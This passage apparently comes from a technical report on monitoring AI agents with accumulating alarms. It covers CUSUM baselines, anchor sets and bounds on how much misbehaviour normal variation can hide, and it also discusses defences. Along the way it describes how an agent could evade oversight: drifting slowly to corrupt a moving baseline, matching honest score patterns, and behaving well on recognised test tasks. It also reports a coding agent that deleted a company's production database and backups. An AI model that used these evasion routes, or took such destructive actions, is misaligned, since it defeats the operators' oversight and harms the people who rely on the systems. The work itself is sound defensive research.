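A moving baseline works well if misbehaviour is more sudden than harmless change. With L = 0.02, it detects most jumps of one standard deviation and tolerates a drift of the same size over 1,000 steps. It is reasonable to expect sudden changes from accidents, such as a tool failure that sends an agent into a loop, but not from an agent or outside attacker that can choose its own pace. The operator has more control over what information the alarm uses than over how suddenly misbehaviour appears, and deployment records or checks on fixed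 items can distinguish some cases that the scores alone can't.

### When corrupted data enter the baseline

Computer-security researchers have studied deliberate corruption of a learned baseline since well before language-model agents. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analyse a detector that averages past data and flags anything too far from the average. They ask how far corrupted data can move that average, in multiples of the distance that triggers an alarm.

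The answer depends mainly on what the detector remembers and how much of its data is corrupted. The last column assumes a memory of 1,000 points and 5,000 corrupted ones:

| How the detector learns | Limit on the displacement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps all data, starting with n points | ln(1 + i/n) after i corrupted points | 1.8 |
| Has a fixed memory of n points | i/n after i corrupted points | 5 |
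| Has a fixed memory, and a share v of new data is corrupted | v/(1 − v), however long it continues | 0.05, for v = 5% |

The first row describes the running mean in a self-starting chart, which becomes harder to move as data accumulate. The second row describes the exponentially weighted average, because one of the update rules Kloft and Laskov analyse is the same formula with L = 1/n. They confirmed on real web traffic that the displacement grows linearly when all the new data are corrupted. The fixed-memory detector's ability to adapt to legitimate change also makes it easy to corrupt.

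In the third row, honest data keep pulling the average back, so the displacement has a ceiling. This is a reason to learn the baseline from many runs, never only from the run being monitored. If one run in twenty misbehaves, the ceiling is about 5% of the alarm distance. If the baseline comes from a single misbehaving run, v is 100% and there is no ceiling. Pooling doesn't help if a new model version misbehaves in every run. The ceiling also assumes that the average of honest data stays the same, so it doesn't cover corruption that happens while honest behaviour is changing.

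As a further defence, Kloft and Laskov limit the false-alarm rate during learning. If the detector starts rejecting too much honest data, it returns to a saved safe state and temporarily stops updating. This works because their detector flags deviations in every direction, so once its average has moved one way, it rejects honest data on the other side. A suspicion alarm responds only to high scores, so an inflated baseline reduces its false alarms and would not trigger this defence. To detect that honest runs now fall well below the baseline, the operator would need a second CUSUM for unusually low scores, like the one Steiner and colleagues ran for surgeons.

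Accidental contamination can do less harm than deliberate contamination. *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (2026) contaminated 5% and then 10% of the calibration data for a monitor of the time between failures. The estimated reference rate was 10.48 at 5% contamination and 10.77 at 10%, and the monitor still performed adequately. The paper warns that this is not a general guarantee, and the contamination wasn't designed to defeat the monitor.

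### Updating only at declared changes

Operators know when they deploy a new model version or add a tool, so the baseline can stay frozen until they declare such a change. A slow rise in scores alone then can't move the baseline.

Each declared change requires a trusted period in which the operator can collect new calibration runs with good reason to believe they are honest. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, are unusually open about this requirement. Their monitor looks for signs that a compromised server is leaking a model's weights through its responses. They calibrate it on trusted harmless traffic, and its false-alarm limit holds only while the prompt distribution, the model and the serving software stay the same. They say that a change in the prompts or the serving software may require recalibration, or separate calibration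 for different kinds of traffic.

They also include the risk of an unlucky calibration in the limit. Their 1% limit consists of a 0.5% chance that the calibration underestimates the normal rates and a 0.5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. If an operator recalibrated and restarted such a monitor every month, the monthly limits would add up to a guaranteed limit of 12% for the year. Keeping the yearly limit at 1% would mean allowing less than 0.1% per month, which requires more calibration data and a higher threshold.

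The operator knows least about the agent during the trusted period. If a new model version misbehaves from its first run, its misbehaviour becomes part of the new baseline. People therefore need to review the calibration runs, and the operator should compare the new baseline with the old one before accepting it. If the mean score on routine tickets has risen by half a standard deviation, someone should find out which steps caused the increase. Until the new baseline is ready, the old one can stay in use while a reviewer handles the extra false alarms.

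A declared change shouldn't reset the CUSUM total. If an agent's total is 4.5 when a tool is added, a reset would discard the evidence against the agent. An agent with permission to install its own tools could then erase that evidence at any time by installing one, so its installations shouldn't count as declared changes either.

Some changes are never declared, as when a provider apparently changed GPT-4o while keeping the same dated name.

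### Fixed items that reveal a changed judge

An operator can detect an undeclared change by repeatedly measuring something that should stay the same. *Who Drifted* (Yitao Li, June 2026) does this for companies that use a language model as a judge to score their product's answers. When the scores fall, either the product has got worse or the judge has become stricter, and the scores don't show which.

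Li's solution is an anchor set, a fixed collection of items that people have already labelled. The judge scores a randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals, and the monitor records the gap between the judge's score and the human label. The items and labels never change, so a change in the average gap must come from the judge.

The monitor runs two sets of e-processes. The main set looks for a fall in the product's scores. The anchor set's e-processes look for a rise or fall in the judge's gap on each aspect of quality. Their alarms combine in a simple rule:

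- If neither fires, nothing has changed.
- If the anchor alarm fires before the main alarm, or within a set waiting period after it, the judge has changed.
- If the main alarm fires and the anchor alarm doesn't follow within the waiting period, the product has changed.

Li proves four results about this arrangement. The chance that an unchanged judge ever sets off the anchor alarm is at most a chosen limit, which was 10% in the experiments. A change in the product can't affect the anchors, so the same limit applies to the chance of wrongly attributing a decline in the product to the judge. Changing one alarm's settings doesn't affect how the other behaves. Finally, the monitor fails to identify a changed judge as the cause only if the main alarm goes off first and the anchor alarm doesn't follow within the waiting period. A longer wait or more frequent anchors make this error less likely,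 while a more powerful main alarm makes it more likely.

The experiments used 1,498 assistant answers and 1,498 summaries, all with human ratings. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, with a change after item 300, and Li ran 60 streams for each condition. In one test, the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which moved most of the average scores up by between 0.02 and 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Detection depended heavily on the number of anchors and how often the judge scored them:

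| Anchors | One anchor scored every | Changes detected, assistant answers | Changes detected, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 items | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| 150 | 8 items | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| 200 | 5 items | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

Detection was slow even with the largest set. On assistant answers, the median detection came 498 items after the change, by which time the judge had scored about 100 anchors. The monitor never wrongly attributed this change to the product, but that error was unlikely because the main alarm detects only falling scores and the new judge was more lenient.

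A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test, because it lowered the scores and could set off the main alarm. Li ran 120 streams of each kind of item with this change, half of which also included a decline in the product. The correct verdict in all of them was that the judge had changed:

| Waiting period | Product wrongly blamed, assistant answers | Product wrongly blamed, summaries |
|---|---|---|
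| 50 items | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| 150 items | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| 300 items | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

With the longest wait, 300 items, the monitor was right in 110 of 120 streams of assistant answers and in all 120 streams of summaries (the paper's abstract says 240, but its detailed results add up to 120). The prompt lowered the scores for summaries more, so the anchors reacted sooner. Waiting longer didn't reduce the number of real product declines the monitor found (41 of 60 for assistant answers and 56 of 60 for summaries), but it delayed the verdict. The longest wait takes up a quarter of the stream.

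The moving-window test was a rolling z-test on the average gap. It raised an alarm in 75% of unchanged streams, compared with 3% for the e-processes. Li ran it at a 5% significance level after every new anchor, which gave it many chances to raise a false alarm. In the streams of assistant answers where the judge did change, 16 of 60 alarms came before the change.

A Page–Hinkley test, a close relative of CUSUM, gave fewer false alarms. Li set its threshold on 60 separate streams without a change, and it gave false alarms in 8% of unchanged streams of assistant answers. But it detected the new judge model, a small change, in only 8% of streams, the same as its false-alarm rate.

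The method's main configuration still cost about 64% as much as having the stronger judge score every item. The method is also less sensitive to a change that affects only one topic, because all the anchors share the same e-processes. If people's standards change, the old labels become a poor reference and someone has to label the anchors again. When the judge and the product change together, the monitor reports only the judge's change, so the operator has to correct the judge before finding out whether the product changed.

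### Anchors for agent behaviour

An agent operator needs two kinds of anchor. Recorded steps with human labels would show whether the monitor has changed, just as Li's anchors do for a judge. Fixed tasks, which the current agent performs again at intervals in a test environment, would show whether the agent has changed. Together with the live scores, they separate several causes:

| What has changed | Scores on recorded steps | Scores on fixed tasks | Scores on live work |
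|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor | Change | Change | Change |
| The agent's model, without an announcement | Stay the same | Change | Change |
| The mix of users' requests | Stay the same | Stay the same | Change |
| The agent misbehaves only in live work | Stay the same | Stay the same | Change |

Fixed tasks must be repeated more than recorded steps, because an agent rarely does the same task in exactly the same way twice. A shift of 0.25 standard deviations equals three standard errors after about 144 independent steps, or three runs of 50 steps. If neighbouring steps have a correlation of one third, it takes about six runs. An operator could do this many runs every day, and could treat a clear shift as a reason to begin a new trusted period even if the provider has not announced a change.

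A shift on the fixed tasks doesn't prove that the new behaviour is harmless. A new model might take a different but legitimate route through a task, or it might have started copying files it doesn't need, so someone still has to read the runs. The fixed tasks also have to use tools like the ones in the live system, so they go out of date when those tools change.

The last two rows of the table are identical, so anchors don't distinguish a new mix of requests from misbehaviour that occurs only in live work. An agent might misbehave only when it finds real credentials or reads a web page containing planted instructions, and the fixed tasks may include neither situation. An agent might also recognise a task it performs every day and behave well on it. Varying the names and details would make the tasks harder to recognise, but they would no longer be exactly the same each day.

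Separate baselines for each type of request can account for part of the remaining change, provided the request-type labels come from the user, not the agent. If live scores rise within one type of request while scores on the recorded steps and fixed tasks stay the same, the operator should leave the baseline unchanged and have someone read the runs. A moving baseline would have started adjusting to that rise from the first step.

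## How much misbehaviour normal variation can hide

After an operator has labelled the contexts, set a permitted range and checked the anchors, the scores will still vary for reasons nobody can identify. The alarm has to tolerate this variation, so misbehaviour that moves the scores no more than the variation does can go unnoticed. The concealable excess is the most misbehaviour, measured in score units or number of actions, that normal variation can hide from an alarm with a given false-alarm rate. A defender can calculate it without knowing whether the agent intends harm, because an innocent malfunction of the same size is just as hard to detect.

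### What control engineers can promise

The calculation comes from industrial control. Murguia and Ruths assume the worst case, an attacker who can rewrite every sensor reading and who knows the plant, the filter and the detector. They then calculate how far the filter's estimate of the plant could move from the truth without the detector ever firing. In the long run, the error that the attack adds is at most

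C × √α for the chi-square detector, and C × √b for CUSUM

Here α is the chi-square threshold, b is the slack of a CUSUM that adds up squared deviations, and C depends only on the plant and the filter.

With two measurements per step, false-alarm rates from 10% down to 1% put α between 4.60 and 9.21, and the slack b can be close to 2. The chi-square bound is then 1.5 to 2.1 times the CUSUM bound, because Murguia and Ruths's formula takes the square root of α/b, which runs from 2.3 to 4.6. They say the chi-square bound is at least twice as large, but that describes α/b before the square root is taken. In their simulated chemical reactor, where they chose a larger slack, the chi-square bound was 1.28 times the CUSUM bound.

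The long-run bound doesn't depend on CUSUM's threshold. An attack can raise the CUSUM statistic from its normal level to just below the threshold only once, and in a stable plant the effect of doing so gradually fades. After that, the attack can add no more than the slack per step on average.

The windowed chi-square detector allows less deviation than the single-step detector but more than CUSUM. In an example with three measurements and a 5% false-alarm rate, Tunga and colleagues set thresholds that allow a squared deviation of 7.81 per step for the single-step detector, 5.26 for a four-step window and 3.59 for a fifty-step window, while CUSUM allows 3.

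All these bounds assume that the detector raises no alarms. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) also considers attacks that set off alarms at the normal false-alarm rate. Tunga and colleagues warn that such attacks can cause arbitrarily large deviations unless the operator adds other detection methods, because each alarm counts once, however large the deviation that caused it. An operator who only counts an agent's alarms has the same problem, and can avoid it by having someone read the agent's steps behind each alarm.

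### Why the bounds don't carry over to agents

The control-system bounds make three assumptions that don't hold well for agents: the noise has a known distribution, the plant is linear and stable, and harm means error in the filter's estimate.

Even in control systems, larger deviations can go undetected when the engineer doesn't know the exact distribution of the noise. Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks*, assume that the engineer knows only its mean and covariance. A threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate at or below A for every distribution with that mean and covariance is p/A, where p is the number of measurements. For two measurements and a 5% rate, that is 40, compared with about 6 if the noise follows a bell curve. The largest deviation that raises no alarm is therefore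 about 2.6 times as large, the square root of 40/6.

In Renganathan and colleagues' simulation with heavy-tailed noise, the ordinary chi-square detector gave false alarms at 29.81% of steps instead of 5%, while the robust one gave them at 0.83%. The 29.81% looks too high for heavy tails alone. A heavy-tailed distribution of the kind they name, with exactly the covariance they assume, would cross the ordinary threshold only about 6% of the time, so the simulated noise probably had a larger variance as well. Regardless of the simulation, they note that the robust threshold lets an undetected attacker do more damage. They also note that knowing more about the noise, such as whether it is symmetric, would allow a tighter threshold.

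For a single agent score and a 1% false-alarm rate, the same formula gives a threshold of 100, so a step would have to lie ten standard deviations from the mean to raise an alarm, instead of 2.58. The operator would still need to know the mean and variance of honest scores, which are no longer known once the task or model changes. Control engineers are still working on this problem. *False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) proposes a measure of the damage that undetected attacks can do when the noise distribution is uncertain, and says that most earlier robust detectors addressed faults rather than attackers.

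Stability keeps the error bounded. In a stable plant, the effect of each disturbance shrinks over time, so a steady attack produces a steady error. Murguia and Ruths note that without stability the error can grow without limit without triggering the detector. *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (Khazraei and Pajic, 2022) extends the analysis to nonlinear plants and to any detector, so linearity matters less. But the harm an agent does often doesn't fade. If an agent sends a customer list to a stranger, the leak can't be undone, and a second leak adds to the harm.

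The third premise fails most badly. In a plant, the attack can affect the estimate only through the residuals that the detector measures, so a limit on the residuals also limits the harm. An agent's score is a monitor's estimate of how suspicious a step looks, and limiting it doesn't limit the harm in the same way, because a single step can do all the harm. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (Jacobs, 2026) describes such a case at PocketOS, which makes car rental software. One call from the agent to the company's cloud provider deleted the production database and its backups within nine seconds.

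An accumulating alarm could have helped only if the system had held the call until the monitor scored it. Even that might not have been enough in the running example, because a single score of 5 raises an empty total only to 4.5. The agent later explained that it had assumed the deletion would affect only a test environment. A monitor working from the same assumption might have given the call an ordinary score.

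An operator can still put a ceiling on the scores, if not on the harm. CUSUM's total is never less than the plain sum of (score − k) since the start of the run. If the alarm hasn't fired after n steps, the total is below h, so

sum of the scores < h + kn

In the running example, the scores in a 200-step run that raises no alarm add up to less than 5 + 100 = 105. With a single-step chi-square detector that has the same average run length, they can add up to about 654. The advantage of accumulation is larger here than in Murguia and Ruths's comparison, but both limits rise with every further step.

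### Misbehaviour that scores like honest work

The ceiling of 105 applies to one particular rule, and a different rule can do much better if the operator knows that honest scores average 0. A rule that averaged the whole run would detect an average of 0.5 over 200 independent steps nearly every time, because that average is seven standard errors above 0. But if the operator also permits research, where honest scores average 0.5, an average of 0.5 is no longer evidence of misbehaviour.

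The general argument has four steps:

1. A rule that reads only the scores makes its decision from the sequence of scores, perhaps with some random numbers of its own.
2. Suppose some misbehaviour produces every sequence of scores with the same probability as some permitted honest regime does.
3. The rule then fires equally often in both cases.
4. If the false-alarm limit for that regime is 1% of runs, the rule detects the misbehaviour in at most 1% of runs.

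The same limit holds however the rule works, even if it applies a larger model to the same scores, uses a longer window or has a baseline that updates itself.

Control theory has the same result. *Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) describes attacks that leave the distribution of a plant's outputs unchanged, and concludes that no standard detector can recognise them. *Statistical Approach to Detection of Attacks for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) argues that requiring an exact match is too strict when the detector sees only one sequence of outputs, and also counts an attack as hidden if its effect on the output statistics vanishes over time. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) grades attacks by how hard they are to detect and calculates the performance loss possible at each grade, which is the closest counterpart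 to the concealable excess. An agent's operator may have to permit dozens of normal distributions, whereas a plant has only one for an attack to match.

Misbehaviour can stay hidden even when its average score is slightly higher than that of honest work. If misbehaviour on routine tickets brings the average score to 0.52 and honest research averages 0.5, the best possible rule with a 1% false-alarm limit on research would detect the misbehaviour in only about 2% of 200-step runs.

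The second step is the most open to dispute. It requires the whole sequence of scores to match an honest one, including their spread and order, and much real misbehaviour won't. A stolen credential might produce one very high score followed by a dozen ordinary ones, whereas research produces a steady stream of slightly raised scores. A rule based on the pattern of scores can separate the two even if their averages are equal. But to rely on this, an operator would have to know what misbehaviour looks like, and few operators have seen enough of it. The argument therefore gives a limit on what operators can guarantee, though an alarm may well do better in practice.

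The limit also depends on the range of behaviour the operator permits, even if the agent never uses all of it. An agent that has only ever handled routine tickets can hide as much misbehaviour as one that does research, if its alarm is set to allow for research.

### Does context or a second signal remove the limit?

One objection is that a sensible operator would use the type of task as well as the scores. An alarm that takes the task type as input can flag scores on a routine ticket that would be normal only for research.

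This objection is partly right, because the misbehaviour now has to match honest behaviour on routine tickets rather than honest behaviour of any kind. If honest averages on routine tickets stay below 0.1, the shift the alarm must tolerate falls from 0.5 to 0.1. But the four steps apply again to the scores and the label together. Routine tickets still vary for reasons the label doesn't record, and that variation hides misbehaviour of the same size.

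A second signal helps only if it contains new information. *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (Bonczek and Bezzo, 2020) describes a way to catch falsified sensor readings that stay within a detector's limits. The method records only whether each squared residual lies above or below a reference point. In normal operation, the two results occur in known proportions, so a long departure from those proportions is suspicious. This is a useful addition to an alarm that checks only magnitudes, but it uses the same residuals and assumes that their distribution in normal operation is known. The residuals correspond to the scores in the argument above, so adding this rule can't separate two regimes that produce identical scores.

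A signal from a different source can reveal misbehaviour that normal variation hides in the suspicion scores. Suppose the operator also logs how many customer records each step reads, on a standardised scale. Research raises the suspicion score by 0.5 but doesn't change the record count, while some misbehaviour raises both by 0.5. A CUSUM on the record count, with a slack of 0.25, a threshold of about 8.5 and an average of 938 steps between false alarms, detects this misbehaviour in about 31 steps. The best rule using the suspicion scores alone would take 938 steps. Most of this advantage would disappear if research also involved reading more customer records. The operator should therefore choose a second signal that changes little when honest work changes. A suspicion score from a second language model that reads the same transcript may well rise during honest research too.

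### The price of tolerance in detection time

Tolerating a wider range also slows detection of misbehaviour too large to hide. The simplest way to tolerate an honest mean of 0.5 in the running example is to raise the slack from 0.5 to 1 and leave the threshold at 5. Research then gives a false alarm every 938 steps, the same rate as routine tickets had before the change.

In a quiet period, where honest scores average 0, misbehaviour that adds 0.5 now looks exactly like research. Misbehaviour that adds a full unit can still be detected, but its average score only equals the slack, so detection takes about 38 steps instead of 10.

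| Highest honest mean tolerated | Slack | Mean steps to detect a rise of 1 in a quiet period | Mean steps to detect a rise of 0.5 in a quiet period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 10 | 38 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 12 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 17 | 142 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 38 | 938 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 142 | 9,230 |

For the larger rise, the first 0.1 of tolerance delays the alarm by two steps, while going from 0.5 to 0.75 delays it by more than a hundred. An operator therefore has little reason to go without a small margin for unexplained variation. The delay becomes serious when the tolerated range approaches the size of the misbehaviour the operator wants to catch.

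Better tuning recovers only part of the loss. The earlier compromise, a slack of 0.75 with a threshold of 8.5, cuts the 38 steps to 31 but leaves the 938 unchanged.

### Square-root growth and proportional growth

Over a long period, how much misbehaviour an agent can hide depends mainly on whether the operator knows the honest rate or only a range for it.

Suppose first that the operator knows that an honest agent has exactly 5% of its actions flagged, independently of one another. Misbehaviour raises the rate to 5% + ε and keeps it there for n actions. The alarm bets against the 5% rate, and a limit of 1% on false alarms means that it fires when its evidence reaches 100. If the bet is the best one for this particular rise, the logarithm of the evidence grows on average by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two rates at each action. For a small rise, this is approximately

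ε² / (2p(1 − p)), with p = 0.05

The evidence reaches 100 by the end, on average, if n times this amount equals log 100, or 4.61. Writing E = nε for the number of extra flags and solving gives

E = √(2p(1 − p) × n × log 100)

For 10,000 actions, E is √(0.095 × 10,000 × 4.61), or about 66. For 40,000 actions, it is about 132. Quadrupling the number of actions only doubles the number of extra flags that normal variation can hide, because chance variation in a count grows with the square root of the count.

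Now suppose the honest flag rate is usually 5% but can rise to 8%, and the alarm must keep its 1% false-alarm limit throughout that range. When the honest rate is 5%, misbehaviour can add three percentage points before the total rate leaves the permitted range. That is 0.03 × 10,000 = 300 extra flags in 10,000 actions, or 1,200 in 40,000. By the argument about identical scores, no rule based only on the flags can detect this misbehaviour in more than 1% of runs.

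| Actions | Extra flags hidden if the honest rate is known to be 5% | Extra flags hidden if the honest rate may reach 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 66 | 300 |
| 40,000 | 132 | 1,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 661 | 30,000 |

The middle column marks the rise at which detection becomes likely, though smaller rises can sometimes be detected. An alarm tuned to exactly that rise would fire by the end of about 60% of runs. The column's values are approximate, and using the exact divergence instead of the formula for small rises gives 68 and 134 in place of 66 and 132. If neighbouring flags have a correlation of one third, the variance of the count roughly doubles, and 66 becomes about 94.

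The last column leaves out chance variation, which also makes misbehaviour hard to detect when it pushes the rate only slightly above 8%. The same formula with p = 0.08 adds about 82 flags over 10,000 actions and 165 over 40,000. The table therefore understates how much misbehaviour an alarm can miss when it has to tolerate a range.

When the honest rate is known, the excess that can stay hidden falls from 0.66% of all actions after 10,000 actions to 0.33% after 40,000, and it keeps falling. When the rate wanders, it stays at 3% however long the operator watches. After about 490 actions, wandering can hide more than chance can. If the honest rate could rise only to 5.5%, this would take about 17,500 actions. A single agent might never take that many, but an operator who pools 1,000 runs of 50 steps would pass that number in a day.

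Research on covert communication has found both kinds of growth. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, prove that the amount of information a transmission can hide in background noise grows at most with the square root of the transmission's length. Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015), in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, show that this limit applies only if the observations during silence are not a mixture of those that the transmitted signals produce. For an agent, the corresponding condition is that misbehaviour changes the scores in some way. If some harmful actions score exactly like honest ones, their number can grow in proportion to the length of the run without detection, even when the operator knows the baseline perfectly.

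Radio engineers use the word "wall" for the detection limit that an uncertain baseline creates. Tandra and Sahai (2008), in *SNR Walls for Signal Detection*, show that small uncertainties about the noise prevent a detector from finding signals below a certain strength, no matter how long it listens (SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio). *BCI-Walls* (2022) applies the idea to devices that read brain signals and gives the wall as ρ − 1/ρ, where ρ describes how uncertain the noise variance is. If the variance can be anywhere from half its usual value to double, ρ is 2 and the wall is 1.5. Here too, two sources look the same, because a signal that adds 1.5 to a noise variance of 0.5 gives a total of 2, which noise alone can also produce. *Fundamental Limitations in Biomarker Based Early Disease Diagnosis* (2019) finds that repeating a blood test measurement lowers the detection limit indefinitely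 if the test's other parameters are known exactly, but only down to a wall if they aren't.

### From extra flags to harmful actions

An extra flag isn't the same as a harmful action, because the monitor misses some. If it flags a share r of harmful actions and a share p of honest ones, replacing an honest action with a harmful one adds r − p flags on average. The number of harmful actions behind E extra flags is therefore

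E / (r − p)

If normal variation can hide 300 extra flags, it can hide about 670 harmful actions from a monitor that flags half of the harmful actions and 5% of the honest ones. If the monitor flags only a fifth of the harmful actions, and still 5% of the honest ones, normal variation can hide 2,000.

Operators rarely know r for the misbehaviour that worries them, and if r could be as low as p, the calculation gives no upper limit. Scientists who measure weak radioactivity have a similar difficulty when they convert a count into an amount. *Classical and Bayesian statistical methods for low-level metrology* (2024) explains that the detection limit can become infinite when the conversion factor is too uncertain. Operators should therefore report the concealable excess in flags, and convert it to harmful actions only for types of misbehaviour on which the monitor has been tested.

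### What shrinks the room

Watching for longer helps only while chance is the main source of variation. Once the permitted range of normal behaviour matters more, the operator has to narrow that range, observe something else, or limit what the hidden actions can do.

Better context narrows the range. If a label that the agent can't influence explains enough of the variation to lower the permitted maximum flag rate from 8% to 6%, the hidden excess falls from 300 flags to 100 in 10,000 actions. This reduction is proportional to the drop in the maximum, so the best label to add is the one that explains the most variation in honest scores, even if it has nothing to do with security. Each added label also splits the calibration runs into smaller groups, which eventually widens the range again.

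Independent signals reduce how much misbehaviour normal variation can hide, because misbehaviour is less likely to look normal on all of them at once. Records of network traffic, file access and payments are good candidates because they come from the systems the agent acts on. The operator can test a candidate using only honest runs, by checking whether it stays steady when the suspicion score changes with the task.

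Deterministic checks can prevent normal variation from hiding any misbehaviour in the actions they cover. If no honest run pays an account outside an approved list, the normal rate of such payments is zero, so a single one is enough for an alarm. For actions without such a rule, normal variation can hide as much misbehaviour as before.

Caps on irreversible actions limit harm without relying on detection, so they still work when the monitor's scores are useless. If an agent can issue at most 20 refunds a day of up to $50 each without approval, it can lose at most $1,000 a day through refunds, no matter where the alarm threshold is set. Caps are also the natural protection against a single disastrous step. At PocketOS, the cloud provider's interface let one call delete a storage volume without confirmation, the agent's access token had much broader permissions than its task required, and the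 backups were on the same volume as the data. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* concludes that instructions to the model guarantee nothing, and that restrictions have to be built into the interface and the infrastructure.

Random audits avoid the limit because the reviewer reads the action itself instead of its score. If the operator reviews each action with probability q, and the reviewer recognises every harmful one, the chance of finding at least one of m harmful actions is

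1 − (1 − q)^m

Reviewing 1% of 10,000 actions means about 100 reviews. These have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful action if there are 300, a 48% chance if there are 66, and a 1% chance if there is one. Audits therefore work best against many small harms, which are what a wide permitted range hides best, and they would rarely catch a single catastrophic action.

The sample has to come from all actions, including those with low scores, and the agent must not be able to predict which ones will be sampled. If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful actions they read, the 95% chance of detection falls to 78%. A reviewer who sees a single step may not have enough context to judge it. Reading 1% of runs in full provides that context, but if all 300 harmful actions occurred in the same run, the operator has only a 1% chance of finding them. Reviewing a randomly chosen step together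 with the twenty before it is a reasonable compromise, though it requires perhaps twenty times as much reading.
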